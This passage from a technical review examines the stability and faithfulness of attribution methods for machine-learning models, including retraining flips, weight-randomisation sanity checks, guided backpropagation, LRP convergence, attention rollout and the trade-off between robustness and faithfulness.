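| 0.9 | 50% | 48% | 40% | 0% |
| 0.99 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 48% |

Correlation between features widens the range of true differences that retraining can reverse. The exact range is uncertain, because a second experiment in the preprint reports no flips at a correlation of 0.9 and a difference of 0.2, where the table reports a flip rate of 48%. Correlation is not sufficient for flips, and the symmetry argument implies that it is not necessary either, because two independent features with equal effects would also swap places.

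On 52 of 77 public datasets, at least one correlated pair flipped in more than 10% of retrained models. In the breast cancer data, two measurements of tumour size with a correlation of 0.98 flipped 48% of the time. In a dataset of real loans, none of the three correlated pairs flipped, because the features in each pair differed clearly in importance.

### Averaging over models and single predictions

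The preprint recommends averaging the scores of many retrained models and accepting ties. For the two tumour measurements, the flip rate was 45% with one model, 30% with 25 and zero with 50. The zero is probably too low, because only 50 models were available, so every selection of 50 without repeats contained the same models. The preprint's formula predicts about 14%.

These results concern importance averaged over many inputs, not maps of single predictions. Caraker and colleagues argue that single maps are at least as unstable on average, because averaging reduces noise without changing the gap between two features. But averaging can remove the gap. If two features score 10 and 1 on half of the inputs and 1 and 10 on the other half, their averages tie and a tiny change can reverse their order, even though the ranking for each input is stable.

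The theorem also does not explain why some methods are more stable than others under retraining, because it applies equally to every method that ranks features. In the breast cancer data, 41% of pairs were unstable under TreeSHAP, a version of SHAP for tree models, compared with 91% under permutation importance, which shuffles a feature's values and records the loss of accuracy. Caraker and colleagues suggest that SHAP varies less because it averages over many subsets of features. They could test this by varying the number of subsets SHAP averages over on the same retrained models.

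## Stability gained by ignoring the model

No popular attribution method returns the same map for every input, but several use only part of the model, and ignoring the rest may account for some of their stability.

### Maps that never consult the model

In *Explaining AI-Image Detection*, Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues (2026) tested attribution methods on a detector they built for AI-generated photographs in marketplace reviews. The detector combines a pretrained vision encoder, whose weights they froze, with a small classifier (the head) that they trained for the task. They also tested three controls that ignore the model: random noise from a fixed seed, a blob at the centre of the image, and a map of the image's edges.

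On 184 images, they measured infidelity, the gap between the drop in output that a map predicts and the actual drop. For max-sensitivity, they made two slightly noisy copies of each image, computed one minus the rank correlation between each copy's map and the original's, and took the larger of the two values.

| Map | Infidelity | Max-sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 3.31 | 0.91 to 1.09 |
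| Grad-CAM | 2.14 | 0.91 to 1.09 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 1.22 | 0.91 to 1.09 |
| Constant controls | about 1.1 to 1.2 | 0.00 |

A max-sensitivity near 1 means that the pixel rankings before and after adding noise are almost unrelated. The controls score zero automatically because their maps, the noise and the blob, are the same for every image. More surprisingly, they also have lower infidelity than all three gradient-based methods, although the gap to Grad-CAM++ is tiny.

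The infidelity metric may favour evenly spread maps. Each test removed a fifth of the cells, which is 115 cells on the encoder's 24 by 24 grid. If the predicted drop is the sum of the removed cells' scores, then for random scores between 0 and 1 it averages about 58 and typically varies by less than 3. After the metric rescales the scores to fit, the noise map therefore predicts nearly the same drop every time, which is nearly right if removing any fifth of the image has a similar effect. Predictions from a map with a few high scores vary more, and the metric penalises them more when they are wrong.

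A deletion test distinguished the controls from the informative methods. Kuturin and colleagues blurred regions in order of their scores and measured how much more the detector's output fell than when they blurred regions in the order given by a random map.

| Map | Advantage on 200 edited photographs | Advantage on 60 fully synthetic images |
|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.177 | 0.106 |
| Occlusion | 0.176 | 0.113 |
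| Attention rollout | 0.159 | 0.078 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.128 | 0.069 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.119 | 0.069 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.006 | −0.042 |
| Grad-CAM++ | −0.002 | −0.016 |
| Centre blob | 0.037 | −0.058 |
| Edge map | 0.015 | −0.037 |

The 95% confidence intervals for the first five methods lie above zero in both columns. Neither control beat the random map, and the centre blob did significantly worse on the synthetic images. The test may favour occlusion, which also works by blurring regions. Even so, a map can have excellent stability and infidelity scores and still fail to identify anything that affects the model's output.

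### Near-uniform maps

Attention rollout was the most stable method that Kuturin and colleagues measured. When they recompressed the images as lower-quality JPEGs, the rank correlation between the old and new rollout maps was 0.996 on edited photographs and 0.994 on synthetic images. This test used only ten images and left out RISE and occlusion.

RISE and attention rollout also had the lowest max-sensitivity scores on ViT-B/16 in the benchmark by Nishankar and colleagues, and they produced the flattest maps. RISE had sparseness scores of 0.022 to 0.036 and rollout had 0.126, where zero is a uniform map. No other method scored below 0.27 on any backbone.

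Across the whole benchmark, methods with flatter attributions tend to be more stable. Ranking the eleven methods with complete results from least to most sparse on average gives nearly the same order as ranking them from most to least stable, with a rank correlation of 0.90. RISE is first, SmoothGrad second and LIME last in both rankings. The relationship also holds within some methods. Across the eight backbones, the rank correlation between sparseness and max-sensitivity is 0.93 for Grad-CAM and 0.90 for LIME, but −0.05 for SmoothGrad.

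Part of this relationship probably comes from the metric, because a constant background lowers a map's relative change. That could explain much of RISE's low score, but it can't explain rollout's result in the JPEG test, which used rank correlation. A constant background doesn't affect rank correlation, and a flat map's ranking should be easier to disturb because its scores are close together.

A nearly uniform map can also rank the features correctly. RISE did best in the deletion test on edited photographs, and it had the best faithfulness estimate on three of the eight backbones. This estimate measures whether removing higher-scoring features reduces the output more. Rollout had the worst faithfulness estimate of the 13 methods on ViT-B/16 but came third in the deletion test. The faithfulness estimates are weak evidence because the differences between methods were not quite significant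 after correction (p = 0.055).

Rollout does ignore part of the model, though, because it multiplies the encoder's attention matrices and doesn't use the trained head. Kuturin and colleagues used the same frozen encoder in two detectors, so rollout gives both the same map for a given image. Yet one detector classified 96 of 100 edited photographs as real, while the other classified 75 of 200 as fake. A rollout map can show where the encoder gathers information, but not why the two detectors disagree.

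### The weight-randomisation test

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed a test to detect methods that ignore the model. They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, starting at the output layer and working back towards the input, and compared each new map with the original. The randomised network no longer makes meaningful predictions, so a map that explains the predictions should change. They tested an Inception v3 network on ImageNet and smaller networks on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST.

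| Method | Effect of randomising the weights |
|---|---|
| Gradient, Grad-CAM | The map changes |
| Integrated gradients, gradient times input | The outline of the object remains, but the signs are lost |
| Guided backpropagation, Guided Grad-CAM | The map hardly changes |

Guided Grad-CAM multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a guided backpropagation map, so it inherits guided backpropagation's insensitivity to the model. Whether Grad-CAM itself appears sensitive depends on the measure. By structural similarity on Inception v3, its maps stayed about as close to the originals as those of the two guided methods.

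For integrated gradients and gradient times input, the rank correlation between signed scores fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized, but the correlation between absolute values stayed much higher. Both methods multiply by the input, which explains the difference. A black background pixel in MNIST has a value of zero, so its score is zero whatever the gradient is, and the digit's outline remains visible however the weights change.

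A method that keeps the image's outline when the model's weights change is not necessarily stable when the input changes. In the benchmark, gradient times input was less stable than the plain gradient on all eight backbones, although it preserves far more of the image after the weights are randomised.

Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on randomly shuffled labels until the networks had memorised over 95% of them. The gradient, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM maps differed substantially from those of networks trained on the correct labels. Guided backpropagation still gave positive scores to most of each digit, which an observer could mistake for a sensible explanation.

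"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" compares such maps to the output of an edge detector, which uses no model at all. It shows that even a single convolutional layer with a random 3 by 3 filter can highlight edges. The gradient at a pixel depends on which nearby ReLU units are active. In a uniform region, all the units are in the same state, so every pixel has the same gradient. An edge changes which units are active, and so changes the gradient. The convolutional architecture therefore produces some of the map's structure before any training.

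### Why guided backpropagation resembles the image

Guided backpropagation keeps only the positive gradients at active ReLU units. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) argue in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* that this partly reconstructs the input image, independently of the network's decision.

A network with one hidden layer and random weights illustrates the effect. Let

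$$f(x)=\sum_k v_k\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_k\cdot x)$$

where each $w_k$ is a vector of input weights and $v_k$ is the unit's output weight. The guided map is

$$\phi=\sum_{k:\;w_k\cdot x>0,\;v_k>0}v_k\,w_k$$

A unit is active only if $w_k\cdot x$ is positive, so the weight vectors of the active units point slightly towards $x$ on average. Guided backpropagation adds these vectors with positive multipliers, so their components along $x$ add up while their other components tend to cancel, and the sum approaches a multiple of the image. If all the weights follow a standard normal distribution and there are 100 hidden units per pixel, the cosine similarity between the map and the image is about 0.95. The plain gradient also includes the units with negative $v_k$, which cancel the components along $x$ and leave something close to noise.

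An attribution map that copies the image is very stable. It changes by 1% when the image changes by 1%, and it looks the same for every class and every set of random weights. In this example, guided backpropagation is stable because it discards the signs that distinguish one output from another.

In a trained network, however, guided backpropagation can be unstable under attack. Dombrowski and colleagues changed the maps of six methods, including guided backpropagation, to match arbitrary targets while keeping the network's output almost constant. The early layers still affect the map, so an attacker can exploit them even if the later layers have little influence.

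### Products of non-negative matrices

Some versions of LRP lose information about the later layers for a different reason. The $z^+$-rule, which several modified backpropagation methods use, passes relevance back only through positive contributions:

$$R_i=\sum_j\frac{[z_{ij}]^+}{\sum_{i'}[z_{i'j}]^+}\,R_j$$

Here $[z]^+$ means $z$ if it is positive and zero otherwise. The fractions for one layer form a matrix with no negative entries. The attribution map is the product of all the layers' matrices, multiplied by a vector that selects the class to explain.

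Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) prove in *When Explanations Lie* that an infinite product of non-negative matrices converges to a matrix of rank 1, in which every column is a multiple of the same vector. The theorem assumes that the matrices approach a limit with no column of zeros and no two orthogonal columns. Multiplying a rank-1 matrix by any vector gives a result along the same line, so the class can affect only the size and sign of the map.

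Suppose that every layer has the matrix

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}0.7&0.4\\0.3&0.6\end{pmatrix}$$

The vector (1, 0) selects "cat" and (0, 1) selects "dog". The maps for the two classes converge quickly as the number of layers grows.

| Layers | Map for "cat" | Map for "dog" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.7000, 0.3000) | (0.4000, 0.6000) |
| 2 | (0.6100, 0.3900) | (0.5200, 0.4800) |
| 5 | (0.5725, 0.4275) | (0.5700, 0.4300) |
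| 10 | (0.5714, 0.4286) | (0.5714, 0.4286) |

Each multiplication mixes the columns using positive weights, so the new columns lie between the old ones. In this example, the difference between the two maps shrinks to 30% of its size at every layer. Any small disturbance that leaves the total relevance unchanged shrinks at the same rate. If noise in the input shifts 0.1 of the relevance from one unit to another at the top of a ten-layer network, the final map changes by less than a millionth.

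This makes the map insensitive to the later layers, but it doesn't guarantee stability under input perturbations. The matrices contain the activations, so changing the input also changes the matrices near it, where few layers remain to damp the effect.

Negative entries can prevent the convergence. Replacing $A$ with

$$B=\begin{pmatrix}1.4&-0.3\\-0.4&1.3\end{pmatrix}$$

makes the difference between the maps grow by a factor of 1.7 per layer, or about 14 over five layers. The map then depends strongly on the class, but the same growth amplifies noise. This may be why Sixt and colleagues found that LRP with large negative contributions does not converge but produces noisy maps.

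The experiments used VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a small CIFAR-10 network, with 200 images for each. On VGG-16, the $z^+$-rule produced almost identical maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" on one image. The reported difference between the maps was 0.000371 after both were rescaled to between 0 and 1. All the modified backpropagation methods tested lost information about the later layers except DeepLIFT, which lets positive and negative relevance affect each other. Removing this mixing made DeepLIFT converge too, as the theory predicted. This is strong evidence for the mechanism, because the ablation changed only the supposed cause.

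The result doesn't apply to LRP's basic rule. That rule keeps negative contributions and is equivalent to gradient times input in a ReLU network without biases, so it does not converge. Convolutional layers converge more slowly than dense ones because each unit depends on only part of the image.

Attention rollout also multiplies non-negative matrices, although Sixt and colleagues did not study it. If every patch distributed its attention in the same way, each layer would halve the differences between the rows of the product, because rollout averages attention with the identity matrix. After the twelve layers of ViT-B/16, only 1/4096 of the original differences would remain. The classification token's row would then be almost the same as any other row, and the last layer could hardly affect the map. Real attention varies between patches, so the rows should converge more slowly, but the calculation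 suggests how rollout could be insensitive to later attention layers as well as to the head.

### Replies to the randomisation results

One reply is that LRP can be stable for good reasons. *Gradient-Based Vs. Propagation-Based Explanations* (Montavon, 2019) argues that LRP's continuity comes from the design of its propagation rules. The kink model $f=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-1)$ illustrates how a rule can make explanations continuous. When the input moves from (0.5, 0.51) to (0.5, 0.49), the output falls from 0.01 to 0.

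| Method | First map | Second map |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |
| LRP, basic rule with the bias in the denominator | (0.5, 0.51) | (0, 0) |
| LRP, $z^+$-rule | (0.00495, 0.00505) | (0, 0) |

The $z^+$-rule divides the output of 0.01 by a total contribution of 1.01, so the scores fade smoothly to zero as the unit switches off. The basic rule divides by 0.01, which cancels the small output and leaves a jump in the scores. This model has only one unit, so it has no later layers for the rule to ignore. Montavon's argument therefore counters the claim that LRP is stable only because it loses information about later layers, but not the finding that LRP's maps for a cat and a dog can be nearly identical in a deep network.

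Binder and colleagues (2023) question the test in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations*. They argue that uninformative, noisy maps can easily pass it, so passing doesn't prove that a method is good. For example, a method that draws new random scores every time produces maps that look completely different after randomisation, so it passes without using the model at all.

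Another argument is that a correct map should sometimes stay similar when the later layers are randomised, because the earlier activations don't change. Suppose two channels have activations of 10 and 0.1, and the next layer multiplies each by a random weight drawn independently from the same normal distribution centred on zero. The first channel contributes more in 99.4% of cases. A map that accurately shows the size of each contribution would keep highlighting the first channel's region, even though the network's learned prediction is gone.

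This weakens the conclusion that any method whose map persists after randomisation must be ignoring the model. It doesn't affect the class-insensitivity result, because Sixt and colleagues compared two classes in the same trained network and their theorem doesn't involve random weights.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) gives further evidence that the test's result depends on the task. It used images with several objects and trained separate networks to classify different ones. Guided backpropagation highlighted the object that determined each network's answer, and its maps for these networks looked different from its maps for a random network. Almost any map that follows an image's edges will highlight the object in a single-object photograph, but when there are several objects, a map that only copied the image would highlight all of them. The result shows that guided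 backpropagation can reflect what a network has learned, although it doesn't show which layers supply that information.

Theorists also disagree about what these maps mean. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) argues that earlier theories describe known behaviour without predicting anything new, although the DeepLIFT ablation is a counterexample. The paper proposes instead that modified backpropagation maps represent the input information that the network uses, rather than a score for each input. If so, the maps' surviving randomisation counts less against them, but they would still mislead a user who reads them as scores for a particular class.

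### Is there a necessary trade-off?

Smoothing can make a map less faithful, and several of the stable methods above lose information about the model. But Tan and Tian (2023) argue in *Robust Explanation for Free or At the Cost of Faithfulness* that explanations of a robust model can be robust without losing faithfulness. For a fragile model, they argue, making the explanations more robust can make them less faithful, and they prove that this trade-off exists for SmoothGrad.

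A short argument proves a trade-off for every method if faithfulness means closeness to the model's gradient $g$. Suppose the map $\phi$ has a Lipschitz constant $L$. By the triangle inequality, its errors at two inputs satisfy

$$\|\phi(x)-g(x)\|+\|\phi(y)-g(y)\|\ge\|g(x)-g(y)\|-L\|x-y\|$$

If the gradient changes more between two inputs than the map can, the map must differ from the gradient at one input or both. In the kink example, the gradient changes by 1.41 over a distance of 0.02. A method with a Lipschitz constant of 4 can change by at most 0.08 over that distance, so its errors at the two points must add up to at least 1.33. SmoothGrad's errors add up to almost that amount, so no equally stable method could follow the gradient much more closely at these two points.

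The inequality allows a map to be perfectly stable and perfectly accurate when the model is linear, because the gradient is then constant and the right-hand side is never positive. The proof also depends on the definition of faithfulness. When the user wants to know the effect of changing a feature by 0.1, SmoothGrad is more stable and more accurate than the gradient at the same kink, as the discussion of locality showed.

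Outside such proofs, the evidence for a trade-off between stability and faithfulness comes from results for particular methods and models. Kiourti and colleagues found that SmoothGrad was the second most robust of eight methods and the least faithful, which fits a trade-off. RISE does not fit, since it ranked first for stability in one benchmark and scored best on the deletion test on edited photographs in another. Comparing stability and faithfulness on the same networks, with the constant background removed from RISE's maps, would show whether RISE avoids the trade-off or only appears to because of how the first benchmark measures stability.
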